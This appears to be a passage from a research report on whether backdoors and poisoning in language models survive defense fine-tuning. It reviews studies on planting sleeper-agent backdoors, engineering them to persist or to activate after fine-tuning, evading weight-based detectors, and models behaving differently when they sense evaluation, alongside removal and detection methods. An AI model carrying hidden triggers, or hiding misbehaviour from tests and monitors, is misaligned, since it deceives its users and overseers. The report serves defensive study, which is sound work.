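| File path | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| File path | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

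Graf and colleagues found the opposite, with larger models generally keeping less of the planted preference after SFT. With 0.1% poison, 40% of the preference remained in the model with 65 million parameters, 28% at 150 million, 25% at 260 million, 4% at 709 million and 14% at 1.3 billion. The largest commercial models are the most exposed if persistence keeps rising with size, as in the earlier result, but fine-tuning cleans them best if it keeps falling, as Graf and colleagues found.

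Part of the conflict comes from what each group measured. Graf and colleagues report the fraction of an effect that remains, while Hu and colleagues report the strength of the final effect. The difference is clearest at the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, where the preference in the pretrained models grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. After SFT, the smallest model had 1.8 points left and the largest had 2.3, so the fraction remaining fell sharply with size even though the final effect did not. At 0.1%, the final effect did shrink with size, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the conflict.

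It's also impossible to calculate a comparable fraction for the agents, because the pretrained models could barely show the behavior before they had learned the format. A larger model may score higher at the end because it learned the rule better, because it retained more of it, or because it is better at writing commands in general. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training, but their results don't distinguish this from the other two explanations.

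The type of behavior is probably the most important difference. A preference between two companies can show up in ordinary conversation, where a capable model may learn from the chat data to be more balanced. If a trigger never appears in the clean data, SFT has no chance to correct the model's response to it. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this. They planted several behaviors in models of the same sizes with the same later training, and found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, while the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size. The slanted beliefs they planted also persisted in models larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained, so it is risky to assume that such preferences vanish with scale.

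Model size was also confounded with length of training, so these comparisons can't show which one is responsible for a difference between models. Hu and colleagues gave every model in their main runs the same 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40, so their larger models saw more text and, at a given rate, more poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) tested models at several points during pretraining and found that sensitivity to poison depends on both model size and how far training has progressed.

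The poison also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short passages many times in each experiment, whereas Hu and colleagues used a large collection of documents that varied in topic and style. A model trained on varied documents may learn a rule that carries over to new situations, while one trained on repeated passages may learn something closer to a phrase. Neither group tested whether variety changes the effect of size.

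Some of the apparent trends may be noise. Graf and colleagues scored each model on 20 held-out passages for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of a point or two means little. Hu and colleagues also made single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, each on a corpus of roughly the recommended length for the model's size. Success within 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These results conflict with their statement that success rises with size in every configuration, but the runs in the table above varied too much for single runs to refute the trend.

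Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. That seems too confident for a trend over three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A defense developer would be just as unwise to choose a larger base model in the hope that fine-tuning will remove the effects of poisoning more effectively.

### How close are these tests to defense fine-tuning?

The models were small by commercial standards, but so are some defense-tuned models. The largest model in these experiments to go through both SFT and DPO had 7 billion parameters, as many as the Army's TRACLM. But the experimental model was pretrained on only 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full Dolma corpus, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models were not fully trained. A modern commercial model may be trained on more than 100 times as much text, and it is unknown how the extra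 clean text would affect a backdoor's chances of surviving post-training.

Hu and colleagues left out midtraining, a stage many developers now add between pretraining and post-training to give the model a concentrated dose of high-quality text. They say its effect on poison is unknown, but other studies suggest it might help. Banaei and colleagues found that billions of tokens of further pretraining erased most of the trace of a harmless document. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues also found that continued clean pretraining weakened the backdoor, but slowly. In one run, each tenfold increase in clean training steps lowered the backdoor's success rate by about the same amount. The clean training also stopped the model from reacting to strings similar to the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

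The planted behaviors were mostly simple. The command in the agent experiments is a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that an attacker could plant commands that adapt to the computer they run on. The attacker can still change the script that the command downloads, which makes the fixed string less limiting, but the download would fail on a network without internet access. For a military user, a subtler behavior might be worse, such as slightly wrong advice about one type of equipment. The slanted comparisons come closest to that, but none of the studies combined such a slant with a trigger.

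The clean data in these experiments consisted of general conversation, safety examples, command-line tasks and ordinary web text, and none of the experiments used a military fine-tuning set. They also didn't reproduce the usual sequence, in which a company finishes its own post-training and a defense developer then adds another round. That second round could weaken a backdoor that survived the first.

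In some respects, though, defense fine-tuning is lighter than the clean training that these backdoors survived. Hu and colleagues ran SFT for about 11,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, whereas EdgeRunner got its best results at 10⁻⁶ or lower. SALUTE's continued pretraining used 107 million tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues used about nine times as many, on much smaller models pretrained on only 5 to 10 billion tokens, and the secret replies' scores did not drop. EdgeRunner used more records (1.6 million) than Hu and colleagues, but there is little reason to expect a larger dataset about other subjects to make up for such low learning rates.

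A defense developer could test this without pretraining anything. In the agent experiments, pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 high-end chips, but SFT took less than eight hours on eight. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose makers put harmless triggers in the pretraining data so that others could study them. Some of these triggers make the model switch languages. Zhang and colleagues also planned to release 105 of their models, saved at different stages of training. A developer could run its own military fine-tuning recipe on models like these and measure how often the known triggers still work. The results would apply only to the behaviors planted in those models, but they would be the first measurement of how military fine-tuning data affects a backdoor from pretraining.

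## Experiments that plant a backdoor and then try to train it out

A dishonest supplier has more control over a model's training than a stranger who can only post text on the web, and an insider with access to the weights might too. Either could train a backdoor into a finished model, using as many examples as needed, and check that it works before release. Experiments that plant backdoors this way are much cheaper than those that poison pretraining, so researchers have run them on larger models. Clean training removed some of the backdoors within a few dozen steps and left others fully working.

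### Sleeper Agents

In the founding study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the main results. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated the next. Others repeated a hostile sentence instead of answering the question when the prompt contained a fixed trigger string.

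Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and then penalizes the misbehavior. None of this safety training reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, while their behavior without it resembled a clean model's.

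In some settings, adversarial training made the problem worse. The models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to set off the bad behavior. This would have made the backdoor harder for a tester to find, although the real trigger still worked.

Two other findings, which shaped how people read the study, suggested that backdoors would be harder to remove from more capable models. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning better in larger models, though Hubinger and colleagues did not vary model size for supervised fine-tuning. Backdoors also lasted longer in models trained on answers that a model had written after private reasoning that was then deleted.

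The study shows that a developer with full control of a model can plant a behavior that ordinary safety training fails to remove. This is close to the situation of an armed force that downloads a model from a supplier it has no reason to trust. The study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often suppliers release malicious ones.

### Mixed results from replications

Later attempts to repeat the result have been inconsistent. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a report on the Alignment Forum, describes a replication on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained each model until the trigger produced the hostile sentence every time. They then tried to remove the behavior by training on one of two datasets without the trigger. One contained ordinary helpful answers written by a different model, and the other contained similar answers in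 the style of a pirate.

| Model | Training used to plant the backdoor | Effect of ordinary answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Answers written after reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | Answers written without reasoning | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| 70B | Answers written after reasoning, with a different optimizer | Did not remove it | Removed it |
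| 8B | Answers written after reasoning | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | Answers written without reasoning | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

(The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into changes in the weights.)

Reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. They conclude that planting a lasting backdoor is probably harder than Hubinger and colleagues' study implies. They don't say that study's result was wrong, but they predict that training on pirate answers would have removed its backdoor too.

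The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Their explanation for the suppression is that talking like a pirate is a habit that carries over to every input, including those with the trigger. Defense Llama's house style is a milder change of the same sort. If it happened to suppress a backdoor, a later update with a different style might restore the backdoor.

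In some runs the backdoor also faded early in clean training, then returned as the training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tests a model halfway through fine-tuning can't assume the result will hold at the end.

Removing a backdoor often required a high learning rate. Training on pirate answers removed it from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The high rates caused fairly substantial losses on general benchmarks, though the researchers think further training could mostly reverse them. On the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, even full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ failed. EdgeRunner's best learning rates were 10⁻⁶ or lower, at least 30 times smaller than that.

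In informal follow-up work with 15 backdoors in the 8B model, the one factor found to matter consistently was how the backdoor was planted. Backdoors planted with a low-rank adapter were much easier to remove than those planted by full fine-tuning. For the latter, training on pirate answers reduced the planted behavior by only about a quarter on average before math scores fell by 10%. A serious attacker would presumably use full fine-tuning, so studies that plant backdoors with adapters may make removal look too easy.

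### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

A short calculation explains much of this variation. Define the backdoor loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the planted response when the trigger is present. The loss is low when the backdoor is strong. Let g_b be the gradient of this loss, which lists how fast it would rise as each weight increased, and let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_c. To a first approximation, it changes the backdoor loss by

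−η(g_b · g_c),

where the dot product g_b · g_c multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_b = (2, 1) and η = 0.1. The backdoor loss is 0.5, so the trigger produces the planted response with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The table shows what one step does for three possible clean gradients.

| Clean gradient g_c | g_b · g_c | Change in backdoor loss | New probability of planted response |
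|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.1 | 55% |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | 82% |

In the first row, the gradients conflict, and the backdoor weakens even though the clean data contains no reference to it. In the second row, the gradients are unrelated and the backdoor doesn't change. In the third row, they align, so training only on harmless examples strengthens the backdoor.

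Fine-tuning on clean data that lacks the trigger does not directly train against the backdoor. Two random directions in a space of 8 billion dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/90,000 in size. Real gradients overlap more than that because the same weights serve many purposes, but the overlap could either weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

The size of the gradients also matters. If the model already gives the planted response almost every time, its backdoor loss and g_b are both near zero, so a clean step barely changes that loss, whatever the step's direction. If the model already does well on the clean data, g_c is small too. A defense developer who starts with a capable model and uses a low learning rate therefore has little reason to expect any of the three factors in the formula to be large.

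Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this account on agents that fix software. They planted a backdoor in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Its trigger made an agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. They then ran 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 150 of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%.

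The formula predicts the direction of this large reduction, since the clean and backdoor gradients conflicted in all three models at the start. Zhan and colleagues also made variants of the 7B model with backdoors of different strengths while keeping the overlap between the gradients roughly fixed. After identical clean training, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%.

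Reinforcement learning probably left what remained of the backdoor in place partly because it used a hundredth of the learning rate used in fine-tuning and ran for far fewer steps. A developer who counts each stage of post-training as another chance to remove a backdoor may be counting stages that have little effect on it.

More clean training made little difference unless the data changed. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered the 7B model's rate from 20% to 17%. When the researchers switched to new examples, it fell to 2% over a further 3,100 steps. The new examples were recordings of failed attempts at tasks, whereas the old ones were all successes, so novelty may not be the only reason for the difference.

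In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the developer's data overlapped with the attacker's, and more of the backdoor survived fine-tuning (40% at 7B and 49% at 3B). The two versions used different data throughout, so this is only weak evidence that overlap helps a backdoor survive. Such overlap could occur in practice, though, because the general-purpose examples in SALUTE and the Army's TRACLM came from public collections that an attacker could also use.

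### Backdoors engineered to last

An attacker who understands the formula can try to align the gradients. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary backdoors with ones designed to survive fine-tuning. The experiments used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the trigger made them refuse to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. Each model then went through two rounds of clean training. The first used the same review task, and the second used programming and math problems, with some review examples mixed in so that the model would not forget the task.

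Cui and colleagues state that ordinary backdoor methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds, but their detailed results vary more widely. Backdoors planted by ordinary training on poisoned examples lost more than 70% of their initial success, and one fell to zero. Backdoors inserted by editing weights directly lost between 0% and 26%, but these had initially worked only 49% to 69% of the time. Li and colleagues, who surveyed attacks on fine-tuned models and ran their own tests, found that weight-editing attacks are less effective on modern open models than on earlier ones.

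The engineered backdoors kept 99% to 100% of their success in all three models. When Cui and colleagues repeated the second round on one model without the review examples, the rate fell to 67% and the model became worse at judging reviews. Evidently, data that preserves a skill can also preserve a backdoor attached to it. Military developers mix in general examples to preserve skills, although an attacker would have to guess which skills they will try to keep.

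The gradient measurements support the general idea but don't fit the formula exactly. In one model, the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.60 for the engineered backdoor and 0.20 for an ordinary one. Under the formula, positive values should mean that clean training strengthens both backdoors, but the engineered one stayed at 100% and the ordinary one fell to 70%. One reason may be that Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text, whereas the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. The formula also describes a single small training step, and the gradients can change over thousands of steps.

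A 99% survival rate may not carry over to larger models or harder tasks. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the same method to their 7B agent, using the data with some overlap, 52% of attacks succeeded after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. Their own method, which adjusts the model before release, had an 80% success rate on that data.

With no overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's, the results were as follows.

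| Model | Ordinary backdoor after all clean training | Engineered backdoor after all clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 76% |
| 30B | 8% | 36% |

Engineering helped at every size but never came close to guaranteeing success. Zhan and colleagues' attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and what software it would run in. A supplier would often know as much about a military customer, especially one that announces its plans.

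The 30B attack would also have been easy to notice. Planting the backdoor cut the share of a standard set of software problems that the model solved from 34% to 7%, and a customer who compared the delivered model with its published scores would see the drop. The clean 7B model had solved none of the problems, so its score could not fall. These experiments therefore don't show that an attacker can make a backdoor durable in a strong agent without weakening the agent.

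### Behavior that begins only after fine-tuning

An attacker can also make fine-tuning the trigger. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced models that behaved normally when tested as delivered but misbehaved after a customer fine-tuned them on harmless data. They simulated the customer's fine-tuning while planting the behavior, without needing the customer's dataset.

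They tried this with three behaviors in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the first, the model inserts a company's name into its answers. A compromised version of Microsoft's Phi-2 did so in 0.3% of answers before the customer fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised the rate to 47% with programming data, 65% with math data and 44% with medical questions. The rate was only 0.6% after fine-tuning with a general set of instructions and answers, which directly taught the model to respond normally.

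The second behavior was compliance with harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse such requests, so the compromised model has to be compared with an ordinary model that received the same fine-tuning. A compromised 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 56% to 95% after, depending on the dataset. The ordinary version went from 4% to between 11% and 43%. The third behavior, refusing harmless requests, was harder to plant, and the refusal rate reached at most 25%.

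The attack depended heavily on the learning rate in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, although they describe it as robust to the customer's choices. With the 1B Llama model and medical data, the company's name appeared in 44% of answers at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, in 5% at 10⁻⁵, and in under 1% at 10⁻⁴. With a low-rank adapter, it appeared in 9%. EdgeRunner used a lower learning rate than any of these. The light training that makes fine-tuning a poor way to erase a backdoor might therefore also fail to activate a dormant one.

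A developer who relied on safety tests of the base model would miss this attack, but tests after fine-tuning would catch it, since the behavior appeared within a few hundred steps. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest a check that takes less compute: add random noise to the weights, or store them less precisely, and see whether the model starts to misbehave. However, they also made a version in which the behavior appears only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contains a keyword, so routine tests would probably miss it both before and after fine-tuning.

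### Which methods remove backdoors?

The best evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can remove a backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger comes from speech recognition. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger was a particular person's voice. Fine-tuning the speech recognition model Whisper on clean recordings cut the backdoor's success rate to between 0% and 2.3%, even when the recordings did not include that person. But in a second system that combined speech with a language model, clean fine-tuning lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

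Results for language models are generally worse. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one pass through clean data left the backdoors' average success rate at 99% across 17 models. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Clean fine-tuning left average success rates of 69% and 65%. The rates varied so widely around those averages that most of the backdoors must have either nearly vanished or survived nearly intact. A developer who doesn't know which backdoor is present can't tell which outcome to expect.

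A defender who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. This lowered the averages to about 30%. It almost always stopped backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request, but backdoors that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. Training with the right trigger probably failed there because the training prompts were general questions, while the backdoor acted only on programming requests.

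Kim and colleagues got better results by editing the weights. They compared the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, and found that a single direction, a unit vector b, captured most of the difference. If a weight matrix W writes to that internal activity, replacing it with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

stops it from writing anything along b, because bᵀW′ = bᵀW − (bᵀb)(bᵀW) = 0. The edit needs no further training. On its own, though, it damaged the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, since the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusal. Their full method, called NEEDLE, adjusts the edit to protect those directions. It brought average success down to 2% and 5%.

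NEEDLE reduced the model's abilities by less than 1%. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse, which is unsurprising because it is designed to preserve refusals. In the Qwen model, 12% to 16% of those attacks still succeeded. In their main tests, the researchers planted the backdoors with adapters, which may have made them easier to remove.

Kim and colleagues tested some methods that don't require the trigger. One, CROW, trains the model so that its internal activity changes less abruptly from layer to layer. Another, BD-VAX, makes backdoored copies of the model and uses them to locate suspicious parts. CROW worked well on Gemma, though with considerable drawbacks, and poorly on Qwen. The automatic edits in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reduced the backdoors' average success rate to 14% and met the paper's standards for removing the backdoor and preserving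 the model's abilities on 14 of its 17 models. The edits relied on a clean reference, which the customer of a dishonest supplier may not have.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks throughout a passage instead of predicting the next token. Its method searches for the trigger and then trains the backdoor out, so removal depends on the search succeeding. Once the search had identified the trigger, 600 steps of training on 512 clean prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality.

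| Method | Must the defender know the trigger? | Average success left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning, 4B models | No | 69% and 65% | None on average |
| Normal answers to prompts with the trigger, 4B models | Yes | 29% and 30% | 3 to 6 points more harmful answers |
| CROW, 4B models | No | 5% and 63% | Ability down 15% and 4%; on Gemma, 20 points more harmful answers |
| BD-VAX, 4B models | No | 38% and 28% | 1 to 6 points more harmful answers |
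| NEEDLE, 4B models | Yes | 2% and 5% | Ability down less than 1%; on Gemma, 4 points more harmful answers |
| Search and retraining, diffusion models | Yes, but the method finds it | 1% | Almost none |

(Where two figures appear in the third column, the first is for Gemma and the second for Qwen.)

Defenders can instead plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, hoping that this will also remove any unknown ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into each of several models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor had its own trigger and behavior, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other seven still worked.

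In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French, and so did removing the backdoors that controlled capital letters. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Bouger and colleagues added a new trigger and then trained the model to ignore it, which also weakened the language-switching backdoors the model had from pretraining. This is the most encouraging result for a developer who doesn't know which backdoors a model might contain.

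Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence survived almost intact when other kinds were removed, and a planted command for an agent is arguably more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned only to ignore such sequences. A backdoor triggered by a subject or a situation might be unaffected.

Bouger and colleagues also ran a control with the same training but no triggers in the data. The control used about 84 million tokens of educational web text, somewhat less than SALUTE's continued pretraining. In Llama 3.1 8B, this training left all the backdoors as strong as before.

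## Testing, inspecting and containing a fine-tuned model

A buyer who can't count on clean training to remove a backdoor can still try to find out whether the model has one. Inspection methods have improved since 2024, but researchers have mostly tested them on backdoors they planted themselves by fine-tuning small models. The buyer can also limit what the model can do, which doesn't require finding a backdoor. These limits protect much better against harmful actions than against bad advice.

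### What behavioral tests can show

The rule of three is a shortcut for the earlier calculation of how many flawless tests a safety function needs. If a tester puts n independent requests to a model and sees no failures, the 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 30,000 flawless requests, the limit is 1 in 10,000, the highest failure rate that the strictest safety integrity level allows.

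This limit applies to the average failure rate over requests like the ones tested. If a share q of requests contains a trigger, and the trigger works a share s of the time, the backdoor adds qs to that average. Suppose the trigger is the name of a port that comes up in one request in a million, and the model fails every time it does. The average failure rate is then a hundredth of the limit, and there is only a 3% chance that any of 30,000 typical requests mentions the port. But an adversary who starts a crisis at that port can raise q to nearly 1 overnight. IARPA (2024), the research agency of the US intelligence community, warns of triggers like this, which exist naturally in the world but appear only when the adversary wants to manipulate the AI.

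Testers can do better than random sampling if they have some idea what to look for. They could put each of the world's ports in a request, which would expose this backdoor if they could recognize a failure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls testing for known behaviors relatively straightforward and unknown manipulation the harder problem. It is harder, for example, to find a trigger that could be any string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens, so trying 30,000 a day would take three million years. Even a tester who knows the trigger may need many attempts to see it work. The rare string in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments worked in 1.8% of single attempts, so a tester would need to try it in about 165 different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it work once.

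Behavioral tests also rely on the model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives reasons to doubt that it will. In some of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. These tests did not involve backdoors, but an attacker could presumably use signs of real deployment as a backdoor's trigger.

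### TrojAI

Inspection methods examine a model's internals, so they might find a backdoor without anyone guessing the trigger. To know how well a method works, we need to test it on backdoors its developers did not build, because they can unintentionally tune it to their own. In IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained models, planted backdoors in some of them, and ran competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen.

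*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results mainly as AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the language-model round of April 2024, the best entries from four teams all scored 1.0. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the models in that round were versions of Llama 2 that NIST had altered with fine-tuning and LoRA. They had about 7 billion parameters, as many as the Army's TRACLM.

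One of the winning detectors, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. In a model with a fixed planted response, the first token of that response makes the rest very likely, whatever the user asked. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token after a set of ordinary prompts, and looks for one that the model continues with a long series of high-probability tokens. This avoids the impossible search over triggers, but it can't work if the planted behavior has no fixed wording.

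The perfect scores were for detecting strong backdoors, because NIST included a poisoned model in the round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 poisoned models that fell short of this standard. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05, so they don't always make detection much harder. Twelve models are also too few to measure the effect well.

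The result is still worrying for defense-tuned models because fine-tuning could leave a backdoor strong enough to be useful to an attacker but too weak for these detectors to find. In Zhan and colleagues' agents, ordinary backdoors still worked 7% to 20% of the time after clean fine-tuning. A buyer who can get both the base model and the fine-tuned version should probably scan both.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The scores and the warning are compatible because the April 2024 round used fixed phrases as both triggers and responses, whereas an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Methods that examine only the weights also became less effective as models grew, and many detectors were very sensitive to training settings and trigger type.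 The program found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data, so a detector's alarm does not prove that someone sabotaged the model.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity as the model processes an input. To build one, a researcher records this activity, a long list of numbers h, on inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that do not. Subtracting the second group's average from the first group's gives a direction d, and the probe scores any new input by the dot product d · h. A high score means the activity resembles the activity recorded when the backdoor is active.

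In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that simple probes could catch sleeper agents. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe the probes as accurate at separating benign from poisoned behavior, but object that the method needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. The 2024 test was not independent, because some of the researchers who made the probes had been on the team that planted the backdoors. But it used versions of Claude, a commercial model, so it was closer to deployed systems than most later work.

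The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on backdoors in 40 of NIST's Llama 2 models. The AUC at the best layer averaged 0.935 overall, 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, using individual features of their internal activity. In both projects the researchers already knew the triggers. *LLM Forensics* also found that the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behavior, so a defender who finds them may still not know how to turn the behavior off.

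Probes are more promising for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it before purchase, because a monitor only has to react when the trigger appears. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes another real-time monitor, which detects unusual changes in the meaning of a model's answers. It was 92.5% accurate with no false positives, but it was tested on only one backdoored model, and the paper leaves larger tests to future work.

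### Scanners that need no trigger

Microsoft's scanner, the subject of Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper, assumes that the defender has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways, which often yields fragments of its training examples. Next, it looks for strings that recur in this output, and scores each one on three signs that it might be a trigger:

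- The model pays little attention to the string when it processes the rest of the prompt.
- The entropy of the output, −Σ p log p, falls. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain.
- The model's normal answer becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

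It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20% (at 95% confidence). BAIT did worse in the same tests, finding between 43% and 92% of the fixed-sentence backdoors in the three model families where the comparison is clear. Its results in TrojAI were much better, which illustrates how much a detector's score depends on who built the test.

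Bullwinkel and colleagues' test has the same weakness. They built 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and the two they downloaded followed the same well-known sleeper-agent design. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

Scanning is somewhat easier because inexact triggers often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner may only need to recover part of the string. But clean training can remove this advantage, as it did in Souly and colleagues' German experiment. This is another reason a fine-tuned model could be harder to scan than its base model.

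Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behavior, the reference model learns only the suspect's normal behavior. They then run both models on a broad set of 518 prompt groups and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

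One of their test models had a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out clearly, as did prompts about obsessions with other fiction, so a defender could learn roughly what the trigger was without trying the exact trigger. This might also work for a trigger that is a port name, since prompts about nearby ports could stand out too. It works poorly for an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning.

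Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of them built by other people. The method ranked relevant prompts much higher than chance in all eight, though a few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to triggers, which made the test easier. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two released Chinese models, and for DeepSeek's model no relevant group reached the top ten. A slant spread across a subject may be harder to find this way than a backdoor that switches on abruptly.

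*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, whose automatic edits were described with the removal methods, also tests a detector that examines a model's weights without running the model. In two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, the detector ranked part of the trigger first among all tokens in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. When the attacker trained the model to evade the detector's measurement, the detector found neither of the two backdoors tested, and both still worked every time.

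Evading Haselhorst and colleagues' method weakened the backdoor more. Its success rate fell from 100% to at most 48%, and the version that hid best worked 13% of the time. They tested evasion on only one backdoor, and a 13% success rate might be enough for an attacker if the agent encounters the trigger often.

| Method | Models tested | Backdoors built by others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Versions of Claude | No | Accurate on prompts that activate the backdoor |
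| TrojAI detectors, April 2024 | Llama 2, 7B | Yes | AUC of 1.0 for the best four; near chance at worst on weaker backdoors |
| Semantic drift monitor | One existing model | Yes, one | 92.5% accuracy |
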